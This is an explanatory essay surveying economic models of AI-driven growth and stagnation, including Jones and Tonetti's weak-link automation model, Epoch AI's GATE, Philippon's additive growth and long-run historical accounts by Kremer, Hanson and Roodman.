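Step 2 depends on their key assumption that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the human tasks that remain. They justify it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard. A machine that multiplies large numbers replaces many hours of human work, while people are already efficient at tasks such as walking and recognising objects. If firms had instead automated tasks that needed little labour, the concentration effect would be smaller, and people's own improvement would explain more of past growth.

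In this account, firms switch a task from a worker to a machine when the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. This is why so much TFP growth, an estimated 87 percent, depended on automating new tasks after 1950. Without that automation, machines would have kept improving, but at only a third of the tasks, and their share of income would have fallen almost to zero. In the other sectors, freezing automation would have reduced TFP growth by between 20 percent (computers) and 57 percent (motor vehicles).

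The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the elasticity. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The March instructions for motor vehicles include the fraction of farms that have automated each task as something for ChatGPT to consider, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version.

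### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti next added a research loop like those described earlier. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive, so firms automate more tasks in production and research.

They ran this model with two settings. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate seen in private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

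For each setting, Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens to the last human tasks. Firms might automate all of them by some date, never automate the final 3 percent, or automate an ever larger share without finishing. With the slower machines, growth is almost the same in all three cases for about 75 years. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, while permanent human tasks eventually pull growth down to 0.5 percent a year. This is the assumed rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

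So even the slow simulation contradicts the assumption of constant growth. In the case where firms approach full automation without reaching it, long-run growth is

(feedback × population growth)/(1 − feedback)

where "feedback" measures how strongly ideas, automation and output reinforce one another. Jones and Tonetti estimate it at 0.95. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, this gives long-run growth of 19 percent, although the economy takes far longer than a lifetime to get there. If the feedback were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and at 1 or above growth would explode. In the January draft the feedback was above 1, so a modest revision turned an eventual explosion into a high constant rate while hardly changing the forecast for 2060.

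Part of the early acceleration comes from a technical assumption. To match past data, the model includes a drag of 0.6 points a year on productivity from unidentified causes, and the simulation lets this drag fade slowly to zero. The fading alone could eventually raise growth by 0.6 points, about as much as the whole increase expected by 2075.

The numbers have continued to change. Jones's slides from May 2026 show the slower economy growing slightly faster than in the March draft, and the computer-like economy noticeably faster. Jones and Tonetti released another version in November through the National Bureau of Economic Research. In a journal article that summer, Jones wrote that growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removed nearly all the weak links. Jones went on leave from Stanford at the end of June to work for Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek,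 Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario with growth of 15 percent by 2030.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI to become far more capable, but they think 10 percent growth within 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. In their view, double-digit growth this soon requires all of the following:

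- Firms automate work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that firms have automated.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyber incidents involving AI do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Earlier technologies spread slowly, which is a reason to doubt that automation will be quick. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Electric lighting and home computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous 2005 race for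 driverless vehicles. AI software could spread faster than electricity because it runs on computers that firms already own, but automating physical work does not have this advantage.

The condition about spending is Baumol's effect again, with the addition that some work may stay human because customers want a human to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this the relational sector, where the person who provides a good or service is part of its value. Suppose people always spend 40 percent of their income on such services, whose quantity doesn't grow, while everything else grows by 15 percent a year. Measured growth is then 9 percent.

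Relational work could lower measured growth without limiting what machines can produce. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for output to grow without limit, from supplementary work, which growth does not require. Live music is supplementary because firms can build data centres and power stations without it, whereas a shortage of electricians could stop construction.

Economists have paid less attention to who would buy the output. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle complains that almost all economic studies of AI concentrate on productivity and few address what the higher productivity will be for. Investment matters just as much. In a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, automation leads to growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year, depending on how saving responds, according to *Economist's Automation Model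 Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Cyber incidents are on the list because weak links make failures hurt output more than successes help it. Jones warns that someone could misuse an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes a calculation by Jones and Tonetti about tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68 percent at first. The loss depends heavily on the elasticity. The 68 percent figure corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2, and at 0.5 the same failure would reduce output by about 8 percent.

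Fully automated production could eventually bring growth of 27 percent even without automated research. But the transition could take many decades, so double-digit growth within 15 years probably requires either much faster technical progress or machines that are far more productive from the start.

Listing five conditions can make the combined outcome seem less likely than it is, because the conditions are closely linked. AI that could automate most of the economy within a decade could probably automate much research too, and the high returns would encourage investment. If each condition had a 60 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about 8 percent if they were independent, but close to 60 percent if they nearly always held or failed together. The case against rapid growth therefore depends mostly on how likely fast, economy-wide automation is.

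### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that there is nothing specific to AI in Jones and Tonetti's model, and suggests five changes:

- **Aim research at the bottlenecks.** The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas real companies have strong incentives to work on whatever is holding them back.
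- **Treat AI research separately.** A single stock of ideas cannot represent AI systems that improve AI much faster than other technologies.
- **Let research itself change.** AI might help scientists combine earlier discoveries and choose better experiments, so estimates of research productivity from past decades may be too low.
- **Add digital workers.** Their number could grow through investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour.
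- **Let people and machines share a task.** Better machines would then make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks as well.

Directed research seems the most serious omission, because Baumol's effect creates the incentive for it. As a bottleneck takes a larger share of spending, a company gains more by removing it. Yet high prices have not always produced solutions, and care and teaching still depend on people after decades of being expensive. Adding digital workers would change the model less than it seems, since the model already allows capital to do any task that it can do cheaply enough. The addition amounts to assuming that AI will soon be able to do many more tasks. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building the models.

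Peter McCluskey disagrees more directly about dates. In Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti list tasks likely to stay human for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and attributes almost all of the disagreement to when general-purpose robots will arrive.

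This prediction assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will extend to physical work. McCluskey thinks robot hardware needs fairly ordinary engineering and robot software mostly needs more computing power and data. Neither judgement follows from the test results. Robots would also have to be cheap and numerous to affect GDP.

McCluskey also argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. A shortage of people would then no longer limit growth. But McCluskey expects energy to be one of the remaining constraints, and energy is hard to replace with other inputs over short periods, so a low elasticity would still slow growth while firms built power stations.

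### A model that accelerates easily

The research group Epoch AI built a model in which weak links slow growth much less. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links spending on chips and AI software to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output and further investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in the model's default version, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

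GATE has weak links too. Its default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6, twice the figure Jones and Tonetti used in March. To estimate roughly how much of the difference this explains, suppose machines take over 30 percent of human tasks and do them in unlimited quantities, while workers move to the remaining tasks. Ignoring capital, output rises about 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 0.6 and 1.7-fold with 0.3. If the change takes five years, growth averages 20 or 11 percent a year, respectively. At the automation rate Jones and Tonetti measured, the change would take 21 years, and growth would average 4.4 or 2.5 percent. The speed of automation therefore matters more than the elasticity in this example.

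Epoch AI tried to slow growth in the model by adding three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who lose their tasks cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation.

A serious problem with the default version is that it implies the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output, when the largest announced projects were around $500 billion. Adding the obstacles for developers and investors reduces this to about 15 percent of output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho cannot identify the main cause of the gap. They suggest that the world may be investing too little and that investors may know something the model leaves out. They consider the model's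 default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

GATE's fast path never started because the investment it required was missing, so slow growth since 2025 doesn't tell us much about what would happen if AI could do 30 percent of tasks. But it counts against the model's predictions about timing. GATE also leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology and the need for robots, both of which would slow the growth it forecasts. Including growth in total factor productivity, which it also omits, would make that growth even faster.

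### How fast automation would have to be

The calculation of past automation also gives a way to compare these forecasts. As long as labour's share of income stays constant and people do not get better at their tasks, output per worker grows at the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. The table uses this to show how quickly machines would have to take over half of the tasks that people still do:

| Growth of output per worker | Time to automate half of human tasks, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
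|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 88 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 18 years |
| 30% | 4 years | 7 years |

At the average rate since 1950, automating half of human tasks would take 41 years. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent therefore already assumes a considerable acceleration if the elasticity is 0.3. For 30 percent growth, machines would have to take over half the remaining tasks every four to seven years, even as those tasks became harder to automate.

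Jones and Tonetti ran two simulations with the same elasticity. In one, income becomes infinite before growth in the other has accelerated much, because machines improve faster and firms therefore automate faster. A forecaster who accepts the weak-link argument can still expect rapid growth if AI raises the automation rate severalfold. Jones and Tonetti found that automation in private business had slowed slightly since 2000, but their data end in 2023 at the latest, too early to show the effect of AI agents.

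## How the same models can produce stagnation

If AI does not speed up automation, the standard account of steady growth leads to a slowdown. In the semi-endogenous model, where each percentage gain in productivity takes more research than the last, output per person grows in the long run at

*g* = λ*n*/(1 − φ)

where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. That number cannot outgrow the population forever, so if the population stops growing, long-run growth is zero.

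### A constant or shrinking population

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) uses evidence that λ/(1 − φ) is about one-third. At that value, the number of researchers has to grow by about 6 percent a year to keep output per person growing by 2 percent.

If the number of researchers stops growing, people keep making discoveries and income still rises without limit, but ever more slowly. Suppose λ is 1, research is the only source of growth, and growth starts at 2 percent a year. Income then first doubles after about 120 years and takes more than 900 years to double again.

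A shrinking population has a more drastic effect. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to about 100 years of research at today's level. A finite amount of research produces a finite number of ideas, so income levels off while the population goes on shrinking. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. If growth starts at 1 percent a year, income levels off at 60 to 90 percent above its present level.

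The result doesn't depend on ideas getting harder to find. In Romer's model, φ is 1 and a constant population produces constant growth. If the population shrinks, income levels off in this model too, though at 170 percent above its present level.

Jones thinks the world population could well decline. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself. According to United Nations figures from 2019, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in rich countries on average, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Because ideas cross borders, US growth depends on the number of researchers in every country that produces ideas, so a low American birth rate alone would not stop it. Low birth rates may also not last because, as Jones mentions, groups with many children could become a larger share of the population.

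A smaller workforce would inherit more machines per person, but this would not keep income rising for long. Capital wears out by at least 3 to 5 percent a year, much faster than the population is likely to fall, so the extra machines would soon need replacing. Better education would not make up for missing researchers for long either. If every generation studies for 20 years, its researchers are always more productive than unskilled workers by the same margin, which cannot offset a continuing fall in their number.

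Jones also finds a point beyond which higher birth rates are no longer worth pursuing. In a version of the model where the population falls by half a percent a year, that point comes when productivity growth drops below 0.1 percent. After that, new people would add so few ideas that even a planner who took those ideas into account would let the population shrink. But if productivity is growing by 1 percent a year today, its growth would take more than two centuries to fall that far in the model, so governments would have a long time to respond.

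### Each gain has needed more research

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density grew by about 35 percent a year throughout, so research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on an earlier draft, gives the decline as 6.8 percent a year, or a halving about every ten years.

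This is steep, but chip density doubled about 20 times between 1971 and 2010, so each doubling needed only about 16 percent more researchers than the one before. For the US economy as a whole, Jones estimates that φ is around −2, which means that after productivity doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

Growth per researcher has also fallen sharply in the economy as a whole. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) finds that the number of researchers in advanced countries grew by 4.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2007, while the stock of ideas grew by about 1.6 percent a year. If the stock of ideas grew at a constant rate, as the paper assumes, growth per researcher in 2007 was about a tenth of its 1950 level.

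*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) reports an objection by Alexey Guzey and others that this result depends on measuring progress in percentages. If we count transistors instead, each researcher now adds tens of thousands of times as many to a chip every year as in the 1970s. Both calculations are correct, but forecasting percentage growth requires the one in percentages. The objection is also weaker for the whole economy, where the yearly addition to productivity has not risen nearly as fast as the number of researchers.

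### Sources of growth that run out

Fernald and Jones divide the 2 percent annual growth in US output per hour between 1950 and 2007 into three main parts. More education and other improvements in the workforce contributed 0.4 points, a rising share of workers doing research contributed 1.2, and population growth contributed 0.4. Of these, only population growth can continue indefinitely, though it may stop too. In 2023 Jones put the contribution of population growth at 0.3 points and attributed another 0.3 to better use of people's talents, as employers opened skilled jobs to women and black Americans.

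The contribution from education is already ending. Average schooling among American adults used to rise by almost a year per decade, and each extra year raised a worker's productivity by roughly 6 percent. But the increase in schooling slowed for people born after 1950 and had stopped for the youngest groups in Fernald and Jones's data. Education's effect on growth takes decades to disappear, because the workforce still becomes more educated as older, less educated workers retire.

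Research could keep growing as a share of the economy for much longer. US investment in research, software and entertainment rose from about 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent in recent years, according to Jones. If that share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach about 24 percent around 2090. So although research cannot absorb the whole economy, this does not tightly limit growth this century.

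Growth in research employment has nevertheless slowed. In the United States, it fell from 3.2 percent a year between 1981 and 2002 to 2.1 percent over the next 12 years, and in Japan it fell from 3.3 to 0.5 percent. TFP growth in the US private business sector also fell, from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent in 2003–22. Jones suggests that slower growth in research may explain the slower growth in productivity. The timing does not fit this explanation well, because new research usually takes years to affect productivity.

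In the model, growth would take many decades to fall to its long-run rate of 0.4 percent, even if all the temporary sources of growth ended today.

A rich country can fall behind for reasons the model leaves out, as Japan did. Its GDP per person reached 86 percent of the US level in 1995 but had fallen to 75 percent by the time Fernald and Jones wrote. They find this hard to explain, since in standard theory an economy should recover fully from a financial crisis, as the United States did after the Great Depression.

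### Gordon's case against new great inventions

The economist Robert Gordon made a more historical argument in a 2012 paper and in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He attributes the rapid growth of the century after 1870 to a cluster of great inventions, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and running water in homes. People could get the largest benefits of these inventions only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, but has hardly become faster since the 1950s. Heating and air conditioning made homes comfortable all year, leaving little to improve. Most Americans moved from the countryside to towns, which could also happen only once. In Gordon's view, computers and the internet brought a smaller and shorter burst of growth.

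In the terms of the model, Gordon is making a claim about how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Fernald and Jones write the yearly flow of ideas as

d*A*/d*t* = *R* × *f*(*A*)

where *R* is the number of researchers and *f*(*A*) is how many ideas each one finds when the stock of ideas is *A*. The standard model assumes that *f* keeps the same mathematical form forever. It could instead fall to zero if people run out of ideas, rise and fall with each general purpose technology, or start rising after some future discovery. Past data only reveal *f* for the stocks of ideas that people have already reached. Gordon's examples do show that particular improvements come to an end, but they give little information about whether people will find new kinds.

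The delay between past inventions and their effect on productivity also suggests caution about writing off recent ones. Philippon dates the jump in US productivity to about 1930, decades after the invention of the electric light and the car engine. An economist looking at the statistics in 1920 could easily have concluded that electricity had done little for productivity.

If Gordon is right and growth settles at, say, 1 percent, people will be about 27 percent richer in 2050 than in 2026, and about twice as rich in 2100. At 2 percent, they would be 61 percent richer in 2050 and more than four times as rich in 2100.

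### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon questions whether productivity was ever growing at a constant percentage rate. If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That increase amounted to 2.45 percent growth in 1947, but only about 1.2 percent some 40 years later, when TFP had doubled. Philippon calls this pattern additive growth, and it implies that economists should have expected the productivity slowdown.

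To test this, Philippon fitted two trends to US productivity data for 1947–83, one rising by a constant percentage and the other by a constant amount. Both fitted about equally well. When he extended them to 2019, the constant-amount trend stayed close to actual productivity, while the constant-percentage trend ended far above it. In data for 23 countries going back to 1890, ten-year forecasts that assumed constant-percentage growth had average errors about 30 percent larger than those that assumed constant-amount growth.

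Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board (not Charles Jones), López-Salido and Philippon repeated the comparison with more formal methods in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). They started with a 10 percent probability that growth is additive and updated it based on how well each model forecast US productivity ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 were not enough to distinguish between the two models, but from the 1980s the probability of additive growth was close to 100 percent, apart from a short dip in the 2000s.

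That figure compares only two models. Callum Jones and his co-authors say they could not reject a path that curves upwards less sharply than exponential growth. Their evidence against constant percentage growth is therefore stronger than their evidence for growth by exactly constant amounts.

A comment in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique that found that exponential growth fits better over longer periods, and that the recent advantage of linear growth has more to do with assumptions about random errors. Callum Jones and colleagues still found that linear growth fits better when they let the size of the errors change over time, which partly addresses the critique's second point.

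Philippon largely accepts the first point. In British and then American data, the yearly increase in productivity jumped somewhere between 1650 and 1700, again around 1830, and again around 1930, when it more than tripled. Philippon therefore suggests a model in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year until a new general purpose technology makes that amount larger. Each year has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of such a break. That implies an 11 to 21 percent chance of at least one break by 2050 and a 31 to 52 percent chance by 2100, though three past breaks are very few to base these odds on. A break as large as the one in the 1930s would initially raise growth in output per worker to about 5 percent a year.

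Without a break, the additive model implies that output per worker will be about 32 percent higher in 2050 than in 2026 and about twice as high in 2100. Annual growth would slow from about 1.3 percent today to 1.1 percent in 2050 and 0.8 percent in 2100, and would continue to fall toward zero. Philippon does not call this stagnation, because output per worker rises by a larger amount each year as firms add capital.

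Philippon argues against exponential growth partly by asking what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. Under exponential growth, American workers would be twice as productive today, which he finds implausible. Under additive growth, they would be about 15 percent more productive. This is a good argument against Romer's model, in which a head start lasts forever, but a weak one against the semi-endogenous model, in which people who discover the easier ideas sooner also face the harder ones sooner.

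As Philippon acknowledges, additive growth does not explain why research has become less productive. The number of researchers rose about tenfold between 1950 and 2007, while the yearly addition to productivity stayed roughly the same. These steady additions may therefore have depended on a growing number of researchers, as the 2 percent trend may have. If that number stops growing, Philippon's forecast could be too optimistic.

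### Where more researchers could come from

China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. Fernald and Jones think the two countries contributed almost nothing to the world's new ideas in the second half of the twentieth century. This has changed quickly in China, which produced almost no science and engineering PhDs in 1978 but was producing 25 percent more than the United States by 2010.

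If λ/(1 − φ) is one-third, tripling the number of researchers eventually makes people 44 percent richer, equal to about 18 years of growth at 2 percent. Some of this gain has already happened, since China now does a great deal of research. Other people with the talent to invent never get the chance. Jones reports that women were 4 percent of the inventors in patent statistics in 1976 and 12 percent in 2020. If enough women joined to match the number of men, the number of inventors would rise by 76 percent, enough for about ten years of growth. Each change can happen only once, though both would delay a slowdown considerably.

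Official statistics may also miss recent productivity gains. A study summarised in International Productivity Monitor (2026) found that standard measures may understate US TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, mainly because of investment in software. Such errors are typical early in an investment boom, when firms put work into new systems that the statistics do not fully count as output. If the true error is close to 1.6 points, US productivity growth has not slowed. But the study found much smaller effects in Europe and Japan, so mismeasurement cannot explain the slowdown there.

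An economy could automate nearly all its research and still grow at its old rate, rather than explosively, because AI might only make up for missing human researchers. If the number of human researchers stays constant, keeping growth at 2 percent requires about four times today's research effort in 2050 and about 80 times in 2100. AI would then have to do three-quarters of all research in 2050 and almost 99 percent in 2100.

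### One equation for stagnation and explosion

The semi-endogenous equation for new ideas gives all of these outcomes, depending on how fast research effort grows. Research effort can come from people or machines. The table assumes that λ/(1 − φ) is one-third, that λ is 1, and that growth in 2026 is 2 percent and comes only from research.

| Yearly change in research effort | Income in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Income in 2100 | Growth rate in 2100 |
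|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1.31 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 1.34 | 1.8 | 0.4% |
| +1% | 1.38 | 2.0 | 0.6% |
| +6.1% | 1.61 | 4.3 | 2% |
| +30% | 5.0 | 390 | 9% |

The first three rows hardly differ in 2050, so birth rates are of little use for forecasting the next 25 years. The forecast depends much more on whether research effort keeps growing by about 6 percent a year, and whether machines can make it grow faster.

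In the last row, research effort grows at a fixed rate, so economic growth settles at a new constant rate of about 9 percent. If higher output also pays for more machine researchers, growth can keep accelerating, under the conditions given earlier for automated research. Davidson uses the same kind of theory to explain the distant past, when higher output supported a larger population and more people found more ideas. That feedback has stopped in rich countries, where higher income no longer leads to more births, but machine researchers could restart it.

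Automation would have to cover every essential research task to prevent stagnation permanently. If some of those tasks always need people, and machines cannot make up for having too few, a shrinking population still ends growth, although at a higher income.

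## Whether steady growth is unusual in human history

Income per person cannot have grown by 2 percent a year for long before 1870. Extending the US trend backwards from $3,000 per person in that year gives an income of about $2 a year in 1500, which nobody could have lived on. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated average world income at $467 per person in the year 1 and $566 in 1500 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). That 21 percent rise took 1,500 years, while the same rise now takes about ten years in a frontier economy.

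The steady trend therefore covers about 150 of the last 12,000 years. For most of the rest, output grew almost entirely because population did. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected population estimates going back a million years. From 10,000 BC onwards they give these doubling times:

| Period | Population (millions) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC – AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 1,850 years |
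| 1–1600 | 170 to 545 | 950 years |
| 1600–1800 | 545 to 900 | 280 years |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 120 years |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 67 years |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 37 years |

If the percentage growth rate had been constant, the last column would have the same number in every row. Economists disagree about whether growth sped up continuously, in a few jumps or only once, and their forecasts differ accordingly.

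### More people, more ideas

Kremer explains the acceleration by a feedback loop between population and technology. He draws on Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until people are so poor that births only just replace deaths, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. Kremer combines this with the observation that a larger population contains more inventors, whose discoveries everyone can use.

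Suppose land is fixed and receives a share β (beta) of income, with the rest going to labour. If technology improves by 1 percent, population can grow by 1/β percent before income per person falls back to its old level. With a land share of a third, that is 3 percent. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate *gL*, where *L* is population and *g* is a constant. Population therefore grows at the rate (*g*/β) × *L*, which means that

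d*L*/d*t* = (*g*/β) × *L*²

If growth were steadily exponential, the right-hand side would contain *L* instead of *L*². Because of the square, doubling the population also doubles its growth rate. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and population becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to population history and gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumes was a joke.

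The equation nevertheless fits much of Kremer's data well. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people is associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. For the 425 million people alive in 1500, this predicts growth of 0.22 percent a year, and the estimated rate over the next century was 0.25 percent. For 1960 it predicts 1.6 percent, and the actual rate was 2.0 percent. The equation then fails, because it predicts that the 1990 population of 5.3 billion would grow by 2.8 percent a year and accelerate, but growth had dropped to about 1 percent by 2019.

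Kremer also tested the theory on regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If technology depends on the number of people, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in the order of their size. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered, Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

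This suggests that population matters, though the five regions differ in many ways besides size, including which plants and animals people could domesticate. The model matches the ranking of the regions better than it matches the numbers. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, but the estimate he uses is 0.36.

### A sequence of eras

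Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few long eras, each with its own constant growth rate. The data are a version of the world output series in DeLong (1998), which Hanson extended to two million years ago. In Hanson's preferred model, the eras are:

| Era | Doubling time of world output | Becomes the larger part of the economy |
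|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

In Hanson's interpretation, a new way of producing things begins as a small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. It barely affects total growth until it makes up a large part of the economy. Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so in his model the shift from farming to industry takes centuries, with its midpoint in 2020.

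Farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 140-fold. If a fourth era brought a similar jump, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Even at the slow end of that range, output would grow several million-fold in a year. Hanson estimates when this might happen by assuming that each era lasts a similar number of doublings. One way of counting doublings gives 1976 or 1996, and another gives 2067 or 2075.

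Hanson checked the method by fitting the model only to data up to 1900. The model then predicted a 22-fold rise in output during the twentieth century, but the series rose 37-fold. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves, predicted a 35-fold rise but needs an extra era between farming and industry that is hard to interpret.

The preferred model also fits more recent growth badly. At the midpoint of a transition, growth should be the average of the old and new rates, which implies 5 to 6 percent a year in 2020. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only 3.7 percent a year. DeLong's series adds roughly 0.7 percentage points a year for new and better products that ordinary statistics miss, but this closes less than half of the gap.

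### A continuous acceleration

Roodman treats history as a single process with random shocks. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B* + δ + random shocks

where *Y* is world output, *s* reflects how much people invest, δ is a small negative term for depreciation and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, growth fluctuates around a constant rate. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, as in Kremer's equation for population. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

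In Roodman's model, any value above zero produces infinite output in a finite time. Starting from the world economy of 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That chance is so small because, in the model, the same equation holds for ever, and Roodman does not believe the literal prediction.

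The model fits most of the 12,000 years surprisingly well, but its errors follow a pattern that random shocks would not produce. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was further and further above the model's predictions. Since 1960, each successive figure has been lower in the predicted range than the last. The model does not account for how suddenly the Industrial Revolution came or how steady growth was afterwards.

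The recent errors greatly affect the predicted date. The model calculates the economy's growth rate from its size alone. For output to reach infinity in 2047 with *B* at 0.55, it would have needed to be growing by roughly 6 percent a year in 2019. If growth started from the actual rate of 3.7 percent and accelerated in the same way, output would reach infinity around 2070. Even this later date assumes that growth starts accelerating again, which it has not done for half a century.

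When Roodman fits the equation to output per person, the measure that has grown by 2 percent a year, he gets an absurd result, with the typical simulated history reaching infinite output per person before 6600 BC. The long acceleration is mainly in total output and population, so forecasters should be careful about assuming that it applies to output per person.

Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than growth theory suggests, and that it could fail as well as take off. In one simulation, economic activity uses up natural resources. Output starts to explode as before, but collapses to zero when the resources run out.

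### A single transition

Many economists think growth changed fundamentally just once, around the Industrial Revolution. In *Malthus to Solow* (2002), Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott describe an economy with two technologies. The old one needs land, so population growth keeps people poor. The new one needs only labour and capital. Both improve at constant rates from the beginning, but nobody uses the new one until it becomes profitable. The economy then shifts to it and ends up on the balanced growth path of the Solow model. This resembles the earlier example of robots that nobody buys for 115 years, except that growth becomes steady after the switch.

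To explain the change, Oded Galor and David Weil propose that faster technical progress makes education more valuable, so parents eventually have fewer children and educate them better. Better education then speeds up progress. Roodman considers this perhaps the most comprehensive of the theories, because it covers the long stagnation, the Industrial Revolution and the later fall in birth rates.

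These models predict that modern growth will continue at a steady rate. But most of them were designed to explain one transition, so they include two ways of producing things and cannot predict a switch to a third. Hansen and Prescott's model would produce another break if it included a technology that needed neither land nor workers.

### Guesswork in the early figures

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so economists have reconstructed it, mostly from population. DeLong took the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and applied it to the previous million years. Roodman rejects this method because it extrapolates from a period when societies were escaping the Malthusian trap to a period when they were still in it. He instead assumes an income of $400 per person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills the gaps between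 Maddison's estimates by letting income rise and fall with population.

That assumption can get the direction of a change in income wrong. The Black Death killed so many workers that the survivors could earn more, but in Roodman's series income falls between 1300 and 1400 because population does. DeLong's method puts most of the rise in income from the year 1 to 1500 before the year 1000, while Maddison's figures show income falling slightly until 1000 and rising afterwards. A model fitted to either series partly reproduces the assumptions used to construct that series.

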